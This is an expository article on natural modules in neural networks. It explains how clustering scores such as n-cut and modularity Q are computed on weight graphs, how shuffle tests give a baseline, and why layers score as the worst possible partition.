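# Natural modules in neural networks: dense connections inside, few between, and why layers fail the test

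## What a natural module is and why interpretability looks for one

A natural module in a neural network is a group of neurons with many or strong connections to each other and few or weak connections to the rest of the network. It is called natural because it forms during training rather than being designed by an engineer. The idea comes from network science, which studies systems such as brains and social circles as points joined by lines. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained network turns its inputs into its outputs, adopted the idea because a network that splits into such groups might be understandable one group at a time.

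### From neurons to a graph

A neural network is a program built from many copies of one small calculation, called a neuron. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the result on. A weight is the strength of one connection and can be positive, negative or zero. In a plain feedforward network, neurons are arranged in layers, each containing all the neurons at the same depth, and signals run only from each layer to the next. The first layer holds the input, with one neuron per pixel if the input is an image, the last gives the answer, and the layers between are called hidden layers. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) explains that in a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and the software carries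 out the whole step as one matrix multiplication.

The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them without anyone choosing their values. The program runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little that way. It then repeats this with the next batch. Filan and colleagues trained small networks this way for *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The images measured 28 by 28 pixels, and each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 1,818 neurons, counting the input pixels, and just under 400,000 weights. With 60,000 training images in batches of 128, twenty passes through the data make more than 9,000 rounds of adjustment. A second stage of training, called pruning, then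 set up to 90% of the weights to zero. Even at 90%, about 40,000 weights remain in a network that is tiny by present standards, and reading a list of them would not explain how the network works.

To look for structure in such a list, Filan and colleagues redraw the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arcs. Each neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and outputs. The arc between two neurons in neighbouring layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of −2 and +2 give equally strong arcs, and a weight of zero gives no arc. The graph leaves out biases and any neurons that pruning has cut off entirely. Its arcs have no direction, although the signals in the network do. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, note that most researchers who study neural networks as graphs accept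 this simplification to keep the problem tractable.

A graph of this kind depends only on the weights. Filan and colleagues consider this an advantage because one can analyse the graph without first choosing a set of inputs. The disadvantage is that a large weight leading out of a neuron that almost never activates produces a strong edge, even though that edge carries hardly any signal.

A network is modular to the extent that one can divide its neurons into non-overlapping groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Amer and Maul point out that putting every neuron into one group keeps all the connections inside it without dividing the network, so a usable score has to compare the connections inside a group with some baseline.

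### Rooms, cubicles and subroutines

The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that many complex systems, as different as firms, molecules and economies, are nearly decomposable. This means they consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and weakly, but not negligibly, with parts of other subsystems.

His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal from each other. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. So each room settles almost independently in the short run,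 and in the long run the other rooms affect it only in aggregate. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

Simon writes the heat flows as a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, with only zeros and small numbers outside. The arcs of a neural network can be written in the same kind of table, with neurons in place of cubicles. Looking for natural modules means looking for an ordering of the neurons that makes the blocks appear. Near-decomposability and being a natural module are both matters of degree. The analyst decides how small the numbers outside the blocks must be, and Simon notes that fewer systems meet a stricter limit.

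The comparison is limited because Simon's claim about the building follows from a theorem about systems that change over time according to such a table, whereas a feedforward network computes once per input and stops. Each neuron also applies a fixed function, which may be nonlinear, to its total input, so a small number arriving over a weak arc can sometimes make a large difference to the result. Weak arcs between two groups are therefore a reason to expect that the groups work independently, but not a guarantee.

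Software engineers arrived at a similar idea because they wanted programs that were easy to fix. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, used coupling to mean the strength of the ties between modules, and cohesiveness (later writers say cohesion) to mean how closely the elements within a module belong together. A good design has low coupling and high cohesion. They also showed how quickly coupling grows when modules share data. If M modules share the same N variables, a change or an error can spread along N × M × (M − 1) paths, so three modules that share 25 variables have 150 paths. Yourdon and Constantine (1979), in *Structured Design*, treat coupling as a matter of how much one has to know about one module to understand another.

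This literature is less encouraging for neural networks than it first seems, because Stevens and colleagues define cohesion by purpose. Their scale ranks a module highest when all its elements serve a single function and lowest when they merely happen to sit together. A graph of weights shows how neurons are connected but not what they are for, so a group of neurons could have dense connections inside and few to the rest of the network without having a function that anyone could name.

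Their advice is also meant for people starting from scratch. Stevens and colleagues found it hard to divide an existing program into pieces without making it more complex, because the code overlaps, and Yourdon and Constantine thought it nearly impossible to simplify a finished program much this way. Interpretability researchers usually work with a finished network. If training hasn't already produced loosely coupled groups, drawing the borders differently won't create them.

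### Modules by design and modules by training

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes architectural modularity, which designers build in, from emergent modularity, which arises during training without anyone imposing it. A mixture-of-experts language model has architectural modularity. Its engineers give it a number of subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them will process each piece of text, so the boundaries between experts are known from the design. Researchers have to look for an emergent module in the trained network, and it may not exist. Natural modules are emergent modules, identified by their connections.

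Knowing where a module's borders are doesn't tell anyone what happens inside it. Salatiello reports that networks with built-in modules often fail to specialise when the structure of the task is unknown, as it usually is outside the laboratory. Sun and Guyon cite a similar result, in which end-to-end training was not enough to make a system's modules specialise well.

Training might produce modules that nobody designed if it favours networks with few connections. Salatiello describes simulations in which evolving networks became modular when connections were penalised, and others in which modules appeared when the goals kept changing but were made up of the same sub-goals. Filan and colleagues pruned their networks because they reasoned that if pressure to economise on connections plausibly makes biological networks modular, it might do the same in artificial ones. Simon's explanation of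 modularity in nature carries over poorly to training. He argued that most complex things are built from stable intermediate parts because they form far sooner than things that must come together all at once. A network in training has all its weights from the start and they all change together, so no part has to be stable on its own before the rest exists. These ideas are reasons to look for modules, but they don't show that trained networks have them.

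### What an interpreter would gain

Filan and colleagues hope that an analyst could inspect the function of each module and then combine the results into an account of the whole system. Roughly, the analyst would divide the neurons into groups and list the arcs that cross each group's border, because everything the group receives or sends on travels along them. The analyst would then work out how each group turns its inputs into outputs, treating the rest of the network only as a source of inputs. After that, the analyst would ignore the insides of the groups and study how they feed one another. Programmers do the same when they use a subroutine knowing only what goes in and what comes out.

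Studying independent parts separately can greatly reduce the work, because the work for each part adds up instead of multiplying. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100 to the tenth power combinations, so a thief who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts on average.

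No real network will divide this neatly, and each strong arc between groups reduces the saving. Suppose that group A receives strong arcs from forty neurons in group B. Understanding A then requires knowing what those forty neurons carry, and therefore what B does. If both groups span several layers, B may in turn depend on neurons in A. The analyst then has to study A and B together and gains nothing from having divided them. This is why the criterion requires both dense connections within groups, which identify the neurons to study together, and weak connections between groups, which allow the analyst to study each group separately.

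Modules might also help with repairs. Sun and Guyon observe that if different pieces of a network's knowledge sat in different modules, people could update or troubleshoot each piece separately. This assumes that a group of units identified by its connections also does a distinct job, which only experiments can settle.

Simon suggested that we may largely fail to understand complex systems that are not hierarchic. If so, the world would look nearly decomposable to us whether or not it is. He left the question open. People who hope to find modules in a network could likewise see them where there are none, so they have good reason to want a test that can come out negative.

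### Whether layers already count as modules

Every network comes with one division ready made, the division into layers, and the literature disagrees about whether layers are modules.

Sun and Guyon hold that an elementary layer can be seen as a module on its own. They call an entity modular if it can be broken down into sub-entities. They chose this wide definition because authors in different fields mean different things by the word, usually keeping only one or two properties from a list that includes reuse, replacement, limited interaction and specialised function. Under this definition, a stack of several layers is also a module, as is an entire network when it serves as one part of a larger system. The definition may be right for a survey, but it doesn't help distinguish a good division from a bad one.

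Salatiello's position is less clear. He defines a modular system much as this section does, by strong connections within subsystems and weak connections between them, but he also calls layers "the most widely recognized modules" of deep networks. He argues that each layer works on the output of the layer before and can specialise in one step of the transformation. In networks trained on images, successive layers do respond to more and more global features, from edges and textures up to whole objects. He adds in a footnote that the change is gradual and that neighbouring layers do similar things, especially in very deep networks. Neither the argument nor the footnote is about how strongly the neurons within a layer connect to one another.

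Filan and colleagues reject the claim, with one concession. Layers are modular in the sense that whoever constructs a network can configure each of them individually. But network science requires a module to have strong internal connections, and the neurons of a single layer have no direct connections to each other. They add that layers also fail the dictionary's test, which asks for parts with a specified function, because apart from a little that one can glimpse in image-processing layers nobody can read off what a given layer is for. (Their paper now carries a notice that two later papers supersede it. The point about connections rests on the wiring diagram and not on any of its measurements.)

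At least one layer of a trained network does have replaceability, one of the properties on Sun and Guyon's list. Engineers often adapt a large trained network to a new task by freezing every layer except the last, which they train from scratch. But the last layer is a special case because no layers come after it. If a middle layer is replaced, every later layer receives numbers that its weights were never fitted to.

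Participants in this dispute agree about the wiring but disagree about which property should define a module. Of the proposed properties, the pattern of connections is the only one a researcher can compute from the weights alone.

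## How counting arcs becomes a score

The scores are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand, such as one with three layers of four neurons. Every neuron has an arc to each of the four neurons in the next layer, making 32 arcs. Each layer is divided into a left pair and a right pair. The three left pairs form one track of six neurons, and the three right pairs form another. The 16 arcs within tracks have strength 1, and the 16 arcs between tracks have strength 0.1. The total strength is therefore 16 within tracks and 1.6 between them, or 17.6 in all. Most people who saw a drawing of this network would pick out the two tracks, so a usable score should identify them too.

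### The raw count

The simplest score is the cut, the total strength of all arcs between different groups. Dividing the twelve neurons into tracks gives a cut of 1.6, but putting them all in one group gives a cut of 0, the lowest possible.

Requiring two groups rules out that answer, but the lowest total can still come from splitting off a single neuron. A first-layer neuron has arcs of strength 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so separating it from the other eleven neurons cuts a total strength of 2.2, more than the 1.6 cut by separating the two tracks. If the cross arcs have strength 0.2 instead of 0.1, the tracks are still easy to see, since arcs inside them are five times as strong as arcs between them. But separating the tracks now cuts 3.2, while separating one first-layer neuron cuts only 2.4. Pruning can easily leave a neuron attached by one weak arc, and separating that neuron cuts even less.

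In many graphs, the partition with the smallest cut just separates one node from all the others, according to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007). Shi and Malik (1997) credit the observation to Wu and Leahy, who had used minimum cuts to divide images into regions. Minimizing the cut favors tiny groups because a cut is a sum over arcs, and a tiny group has few arcs to add up.

### Dividing by volume

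The remedy is to compare the strength leaving a group with the group's volume, which is the total strength of the arcs attached to its nodes. Arcs inside the group count twice because both ends are attached to its nodes, and arcs that leave count once. Each track has a strength of 8 inside and 1.6 leaving, so its volume is 2 × 8 + 1.6 = 17.6. The volume of the whole network is 35.2, twice its total strength.

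Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, used this idea to define the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength leaving the group ÷ volume of the group)

The tracks have an n-cut of 1.6/17.6 + 1.6/17.6, or 0.18. Cutting off a single neuron no longer scores best. All of its arcs leave it, so its leaving strength equals its volume and it contributes 1, the most any group can. In the version with cross arcs of 0.2, cutting off one first-layer neuron gives an n-cut of 1.07, compared with 0.33 for the tracks.

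*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) explains n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k groups uniformly at random, then pick one of the arc ends attached to its nodes with probability proportional to the arc's strength, the chance that the arc leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the tracks, this chance is 0.18/2, or about one in eleven.

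Dividing by k also makes larger scores easier to judge. Filan and colleagues used twelve groups and found that untrained networks with the four hidden layers described earlier have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Dividing by 12 shows that about 86% of arc ends, drawn in this way, belong to arcs that leave their group. Twelve groups of equal volume chosen without regard to the arcs would give roughly eleven twelfths, or 92%. So even when the weights are random, a good search can find slightly better groups than ones chosen without regard to the arcs.

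A similar reading uses a walker that steps randomly from node to node, taking strong arcs more often than weak ones. For two groups, von Luxburg shows that the n-cut is the chance that a walker in the first group leaves it in one step, plus the same chance for the second group. She states this for graphs that are not bipartite, meaning that their nodes can't be split into two sets with arcs only between the sets. A plain feedforward network is bipartite because every arc joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. A walker there alternates between odd and even layers and never settles into a steady pattern. The one-step calculation still holds if the starting node is drawn in proportion to its total arc strength, and drawing arc ends instead of walking avoids the problem.

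### The modularity score Q

N-cut does not get rid of the all-inclusive group, which still has nothing leaving it and scores a perfect 0. Merging two groups can never raise the n-cut, so an analyst who let the number of groups vary would always end up with one. The modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in network science, deals with this by subtracting what chance would produce. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over groups:

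Q = sum over all groups of [strength inside ÷ total strength − (volume of the group ÷ total volume)²]

The squared term is the share of strength expected inside the group if arcs were placed at random while every node kept its own total. Each end of a random arc falls in the group with a probability equal to the group's share of the volume, so the probability that both ends do is that share squared. Each track holds 8/17.6 of the strength, or 0.455, against an expected 0.25. The differences of 0.205 per track add up to a Q of 0.41. The all-inclusive group has a Q of 0 because it would contain all the strength even if arcs were placed at random.

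Five partitions of the twelve neurons compare as follows.

| Partition | Groups | Cut | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve neurons together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One first-layer neuron against the rest | 2 | 2.2 | 1.07 | −0.01 |
| Two groups that ignore the tracks, each with one neuron per layer from either track | 2 | 8.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The two tracks | 2 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Each track halved, leaving one neuron per layer in each group | 4 | 9.6 | 2.18 | 0.20 |

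When all groups have the same volume, Q equals 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so for a fixed number of such groups the two scores always rank partitions the same way. They can disagree when the groups are unequal or their number changes. The maximum Q also depends on the number of groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that m equal groups with no arcs between them reach 1 − 1/m. Two groups can therefore score at most 0.5, and 0.41 is close to that.

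### Finding the partition

Both scores apply to a given partition. Twelve neurons can form two groups in 2,047 ways, which a computer can check in an instant. For a network of 1,818 neurons, the size described earlier, the number of ways has 547 digits. Finding the lowest n-cut is also NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Filan and colleagues therefore used spectral clustering, a shortcut that replaces the search with a standard matrix calculation.

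The calculation starts from the adjacency matrix, the table of arc strengths described earlier, with one row and one column per neuron. Each row sums to that neuron's total arc strength, called its degree. In the example, the outer-layer neurons have degree 2.2 and the middle-layer neurons have degree 4.4. The next step divides by the degree, so the graph has to leave out neurons that pruning has cut off entirely, because their degree is zero.

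From this table the computer builds the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every neuron has a number, the normalised Laplacian replaces each neuron's number with the difference between that number and the average of its neighbours' numbers, with stronger arcs counting more in the average.

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Giving every neuron the number 1 always produces an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, because no neuron differs from its neighbours. If the left track gets +1 and the right track gets −1, the weighted average of the numbers neighbouring a first-layer neuron on the left is (1 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.1)/2.2, or 0.82. The neuron's own number differs from this average by 0.18 times itself, and the same is true at every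 other neuron (with the sign of the difference reversed on the right), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.18. A small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers, as they should in a list that marks out groups.

The algorithm then uses the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons. With k = 2, every left-track neuron lands on the point (1, 1) and every right-track neuron on (1, −1). In a real network the points form loose clusters, so the last step groups them using k-means, an ordinary clustering method. It places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so Filan and colleagues tried ten random starts by default, and 100 for some large image-recognition networks whose groups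 were less stable.

The n-cut of the tracks is also 0.18, which is not a coincidence. A partition into two groups can be written as a list that gives each neuron one of two values. Searching for the best such list is hard, but von Luxburg shows that if each neuron can take any number, the problem becomes finding the second eigenvector, which is easy. Its eigenvalue is a lower bound on the n-cut of every two-group partition. The n-cut of the tracks equals this bound, so no other pair of groups can score lower.

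For most networks, turning the numbers back into groups isn't guaranteed to give a good partition. Von Luxburg describes a graph shaped like a ladder with some rungs missing. The best division goes straight across and cuts two arcs. A close relative of the algorithm, which measures a group's size by counting nodes instead of adding up volume, divides the ladder lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, and the result gets worse as the ladder gets longer. She thinks people like spectral methods mainly because they are simple to solve, not because their answers are particularly good. Because the algorithm may miss a better partition, a measured n-cut shows that a network is at least that modular.

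### Scores that chance can produce

A search through so many partitions will find one with a high score in almost any graph. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered graphs of 200 nodes in which every pair had a 2% chance of being linked, so there were no real modules. Such a graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 links inside each, whereas seven groups chosen at random would have about 8 each. By their formulas, the best Q is around 0.5, higher than the 0.41 of the tracks. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that Q has no meaning until one compares it with the Q of a random graph of the same size. That comparison is a better guide than the rule they also mention, that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules.

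N-cut also needs a baseline, which the shuffle test provides. Filan and colleagues take a trained network and randomly shuffle the weights within each layer's weight matrix, so each weight stays between the same two layers. They do this 50 times, turn each shuffled copy into a graph, run the same clustering algorithm on it and compare the n-cuts. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the p-value is just under 0.02, the lowest that 50 copies can give. They also calculate how many standard deviations the trained network's n-cut lies from the average of its shuffles, because the p-value is the same whether the trained network's n-cut is slightly or far below the lowest shuffled one.

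In the twelve-neuron network, each shuffle randomly assigns eight strong and eight weak arcs to the sixteen places between each pair of neighbouring layers. Only 210 of the about 166 million possible outcomes allow any two-group partition with an n-cut as low as 0.18, so the tracks would almost certainly have a lower n-cut than any of the 50 shuffles.

Shuffling keeps each layer's collection of weights and changes only their arrangement, so comparing a network's n-cut with those of its shuffled copies tests whether the arrangement makes the network easier to divide. Filan and colleagues call this comparison a measure of relative clusterability, and the n-cut itself a measure of absolute clusterability. The two measures can disagree. When they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero (L1 regularisation), the average n-cut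 before pruning was 9.06, compared with 10.02 without the penalty, so the penalty made the networks more modular in absolute terms. But shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 6.50. With so many weights near zero, almost any other arrangement of the weights would have been easier to divide than the one training produced.

Researchers who want to study the groups separately need a low n-cut, because they need few strong arcs between the groups, whatever the reason. To find out whether training arranged the weights into groups, they need to compare the network's n-cut with those of its shuffled copies. A network can pass this test with an n-cut only slightly lower than its copies', so a good p-value alone is weak evidence that the groups can be studied separately.

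The baseline for Q preserves each node's total strength but allows random arcs between any two nodes, including two in the same layer, which a plain network doesn't allow. A shuffle keeps the layer structure but not the node totals, because it can scatter one neuron's strong weights across many others. If a few neurons in a trained network have very high totals, that alone may make its n-cut differ from those of its shuffles. Pruning determines which arcs survive as well as how strong they are, so for pruned networks Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter test that shuffles only the non-zero weights and leaves every zero in place.

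### How many groups to ask for

The analyst chooses k, and an n-cut means little without it. Splitting each track in half raises the n-cut from 0.18 to 2.18, although the network is the same. Even divided by k, the n-cut rises from 0.09 to 0.55. Here an analyst would stop at k = 2 because of that jump, but a large network may have no such jump.

Filan and colleagues checked their choice of twelve groups by repeating the test on pruned networks with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups and 320 shuffles each. Of ten ordinary networks trained on MNIST, seven beat all their shuffles with four groups, and all ten did with seven or ten groups. The margin with four groups was small, an average n-cut of 2.000 against 2.042 for the shuffles. With two groups, none of the ten passed, and the trained networks' n-cut was slightly worse than that of their shuffles, at 0.333 against 0.330. They conjecture that their findings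 hold for any number of groups that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

They don't explain the exception, but it may follow from how shuffling works. A shuffle moves weights around within a layer's matrix and leaves the total strength between neighbouring layers unchanged. Any partition that simply separates the early layers from the late ones therefore has exactly the same n-cut before and after shuffling. As a rough check, if the average weight were equally strong at every depth, dividing their network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, very close to what both the trained and the shuffled networks scored. With two groups, the algorithm was probably dividing the network by depth, and the shuffle test can't detect even a good division of that kind.

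One can look for the highest Q over any number of groups, without choosing k in advance, but this also determines how small a group can be, and does so badly. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine thirty cliques, each of five nodes all linked to one another, arranged in a ring with a single link between neighbours. Each clique is clearly a group. Treating them as thirty separate groups gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q gives fifteen groups instead of thirty.

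The ring has 330 links. Each clique has 10 links inside and 2 leaving, so its volume is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. The number of links expected by chance between two given cliques is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring cliques are joined by one link, which is more than expected, so it counts as evidence that they belong together. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains that once groups are small enough compared with the whole graph, the expected number of links between them drops below one, and a single link is then enough to merge them.

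In a graph with L links, maximising Q can merge two groups that have fewer than about √(L/2) links each, even when only one link joins them. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. Groups with many links to the outside can be merged even when they have as many as L/4 links. For a pruned network with 40,000 arcs, all counted equally, the lower threshold is about 141 arcs. Eleven neurons that all connect to the same eleven neurons in the next layer have 121 arcs, so maximising Q could fail to separate this group despite its density. The threshold also rises as networks grow. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend checking whether each group the search returns consists of smaller ones.

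N-cut has no resolution limit of this kind when k is fixed, but the analyst has to choose k. Dividing the ring into fifteen groups would pair up the cliques and give a lower n-cut than dividing it into thirty.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph leaves out directions, signs and biases, which all affect what a network computes, so the score can't reflect them. Without direction, two groups look the same whether one only sends signals to the other or each depends on the other. The difference matters to an interpreter, who can study a group that receives nothing from its neighbour without first understanding the neighbour.

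Ignoring the signs of the weights can also mislead. Suppose two neurons in one group always activate equally and connect to the same neuron in another group with weights of +1 and −1. Their effects cancel, but the graph still has two strong arcs between the groups. And if a large negative bias keeps a neuron from activating, its outgoing arcs still count in full towards the n-cut.

A less obvious problem is that the score depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's bias and incoming weights by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves the network's output the same but changes the graph. Doing this to the two middle neurons of the left track raises the n-cut of the tracks from 0.18 to 0.29. When Filan and colleagues train networks to score better,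 they give the weights into every hidden neuron a standard overall size, because otherwise training could lower the score through rescaling alone. Measures based on the information that neurons exchange are designed to avoid these faults, but they depend on the choice of inputs.

### Detached fragments

N-cut penalises a single isolated neuron, but not an isolated pair. If we add two neurons to the example, with an arc of strength 1 between them and one arc of strength 0.01 to the rest of the network, separating the pair from the original twelve neurons gives an n-cut of about 0.005, far below the 0.18 of the tracks. The pair is a tight group with hardly any outside connections, but finding it doesn't help anyone understand the other twelve neurons.

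Filan and colleagues found that some networks trained under L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Spectral clustering is especially prone to finding such fragments, because every fully detached piece of a graph contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 0 and nearly detached pieces contribute eigenvalues close to 0. If there are a dozen of these pieces, the first twelve eigenvectors describe them rather than the main body of the network.

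They discarded these networks and retrained until the n-cut was clearly above zero, reasoning that the low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network. That was sensible, but it replaced the score with their own judgement. The discarded networks were the most modular of all by the definition of n-cut, and the results for L2 regularisation describe only the networks they kept. Reporting the size of each group alongside the n-cut would let readers see the problem.

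Shuffled copies can break up in the same way. When a few strong weights are scattered among many that are close to zero, some will join pairs of neurons that have no other strong arcs. These fragments give the shuffle a low n-cut, and the trained network looks unmodular by comparison. This may partly explain why the networks trained with L1 regularisation did so much worse than their own shuffles.

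## Why a layer fails the test

The division into layers is a partition, so n-cut and Q both apply to it. For a plain feedforward network, the scores of single layers and of runs of layers follow from the definitions alone.

### The worst score a partition can get

Every arc in a plain network joins neurons in neighbouring layers. A layer therefore has no arcs inside it, and every arc attached to its neurons leaves it. The strength leaving the layer equals its volume, so the layer contributes exactly 1 to the n-cut, and a network with m layers scores

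n-cut of the layers = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m

Each group contributes at most 1 to the n-cut, so no partition into m groups can score worse than the m layers do. In the twelve-neuron network with two tracks, each outer layer has a volume of 8.8 and the middle layer has a volume of 17.6. All of that volume comes from connections to other layers, so each layer contributes 1 and the n-cut is 3.

Assigning neurons to groups at random would give a lower n-cut than grouping them by layer. Random groups of equal volume keep about 1/k of their arc ends inside, where k is the number of groups, so their n-cut is about k − 1, or roughly 2 for three groups. A clustering algorithm does better still. The pruned digit-reading networks of Filan and colleagues have six layers, so their layers have an n-cut of 6. The algorithm split these networks into seven groups with an average n-cut of 4.56. Merging two groups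 never raises the n-cut, so six-group partitions of these networks can also average 4.56 or less.

Q gives a similar verdict. The share of strength inside the groups is zero, which leaves only the term for chance:

Q of the layers = −(sum over layers of (volume of the layer ÷ total volume)²)

The three layers of the example hold a quarter, a half and a quarter of the volume, and no arcs run inside any of them, so Q is −(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625), or −0.375. Putting the first and third layers in one group and the middle layer in another lowers Q to −0.5, because there are still no arcs inside either group and each holds half the volume. *Modularity in Multilayer Networks using Redundancy-based Resolution and Projection-based Inter-Layer Coupling* (2019) cites a result showing that −0.5 is the lowest Q possible in any graph.

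Splitting a layer into single neurons also raises Q. Brandes, Delling and colleagues point out in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that this is always true of a group of nodes with no direct connections between them. The split loses no internal arcs, since there were none, and it reduces the sum of squared volumes. In the example, Q is −0.375 when the twelve neurons are grouped by layer and −0.09 when each is its own group, so by this score it is better not to group them at all than to group them by layer.

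An arguably fairer baseline for Q raises layers only from worse than chance to exactly chance. The usual baseline allows random arcs within a layer, which lowers a layer's score for lacking arcs it could never have had. *NetzCope* (2010), which describes a program for analysing networks, mentions a version of Q that Barber devised for bipartite graphs, in which random arcs can only run between the two sides. A plain network is bipartite, so under this version the expected strength inside a layer is zero. The actual strength is also zero, so the layers score 0.

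Layers get an n-cut of m whatever the values of the weights, so the score is the same in a trained network, an untrained one and every shuffled copy. This shows that a layer is not a natural module, but it is not evidence about what training does.

### Runs of layers

A run of several consecutive layers does have arcs inside it. Take a network with L weight matrices, where L is odd and every matrix has the same total strength T, and divide it in two at the middle matrix. Each half then contains (L − 1)/2 matrices, which add (L − 1) × T to its volume because both ends of their arcs lie inside. The middle matrix adds another T, so the volume is L × T, of which T leaves. Therefore

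n-cut of the two halves = T/(L × T) + T/(L × T) = 2/L

and Q is 1/2 − 1/L. With three matrices the n-cut is 0.67, and with 99 it is 0.02. Q therefore comes within 1/L of 0.5, the ceiling for two groups.

The same arithmetic applies to shorter runs. Suppose a network has twelve layers of four neurons each, joined by eleven matrices in which every weight is 1.

| Division | Groups | n-cut | n-cut ÷ groups | Q |
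|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Runs of two layers | 6 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Runs of three layers | 4 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Runs of four layers | 3 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Runs of six layers | 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The network has learned nothing, and if the biases are equal too, all four neurons in each layer after the first compute the same number. Yet every division into runs of three or more layers has a Q above 0.4, which, as a rule of thumb, usually indicates real modules.

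Depth produces the scores. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and equal weights is a complete bipartite graph, because every hidden neuron connects to every input and every output. *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero* explains that no partition of such a graph has a Q above 0.

The same 2023 paper also proves that removing a single arc gives some partition a positive Q, unless one side of the graph has only one node. Adding a second hidden layer has a larger effect. With all weights still equal in total strength, dividing the network in the middle gives a Q of 0.17.

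The last row of the table has exactly the same scores as the two tracks in the twelve-neuron network, an n-cut of 0.18 and a Q of 0.41. Both divisions cut sixteen arcs. The arcs between the tracks have a strength of 0.1 each, and the arcs inside each track have a total strength of 8. The arcs between the two runs have full strength, but those inside each run have a total strength of 80. The ratio of strength cut to strength inside is therefore the same, although the boundary between the runs is as densely wired as anywhere else in the network.

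Deleting the sixteen arcs affects the two networks very differently. In the network with tracks, every neuron that receives arcs loses 0.2 of its 2.2 incoming strength, about 9%, and an analyst might well ignore the loss at first. In the deep network, the first layer of the second run loses all its input, and the outputs no longer depend on the inputs. N-cut doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over all the arcs attached to a group. A long run has many arcs far from its boundary, so the arcs that cross the boundary have little effect on the average.

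Real networks have matrices of unequal size, which moves the best place to cut. In the network of 1,818 neurons, the first matrix holds 200,704 of the 399,872 weights. If weights are equally strong on average at every depth, cutting through the middle matrix gives an n-cut of 0.43, while cutting through the matrix before it gives 0.34. The engineer's choice of layer widths determines both numbers.

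Dividing a network by depth, into runs of consecutive layers, can't do better than chance on the shuffle test. Shuffling keeps each matrix's total strength, so the n-cut and Q of any such division stay the same. If the baseline in Q also kept each matrix's total, every division by depth would score 0.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested networks divided into two groups. The digit networks failed the shuffle test, but nine of the ten networks trained without dropout on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies. The average n-cut was 0.306, against 0.313 for the copies. A division purely by depth would have had the same score in every copy as in the original network. So either the algorithm found a division in the photograph networks that used more than depth, or it missed the depth division in the copies.

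Training can still affect the score of a run by making one matrix weaker than the others, and the shuffle test would not detect that. But a weak matrix may not mean much. If the neurons in the twelve-layer network are ReLUs, rescaling the seventh layer so that its incoming weights shrink tenfold and its outgoing weights grow tenfold lowers the n-cut of the two halves from 0.18 to 0.013 without changing the output. So a low n-cut for a run of layers is not a sign of modularity without further argument, and the first explanation to rule out is depth alone.

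### Grouping neurons by similar connections

Some researchers instead conclude from the arithmetic that the criterion is wrong for layered networks. Newman and Leicht, in *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*, distinguish assortative structure, in which nodes connect mostly to members of their own group, from disassortative structure, in which they connect mostly to other groups. N-cut and Q are designed to find assortative groups, but a layer is completely disassortative because its nodes connect only to nodes in other layers.

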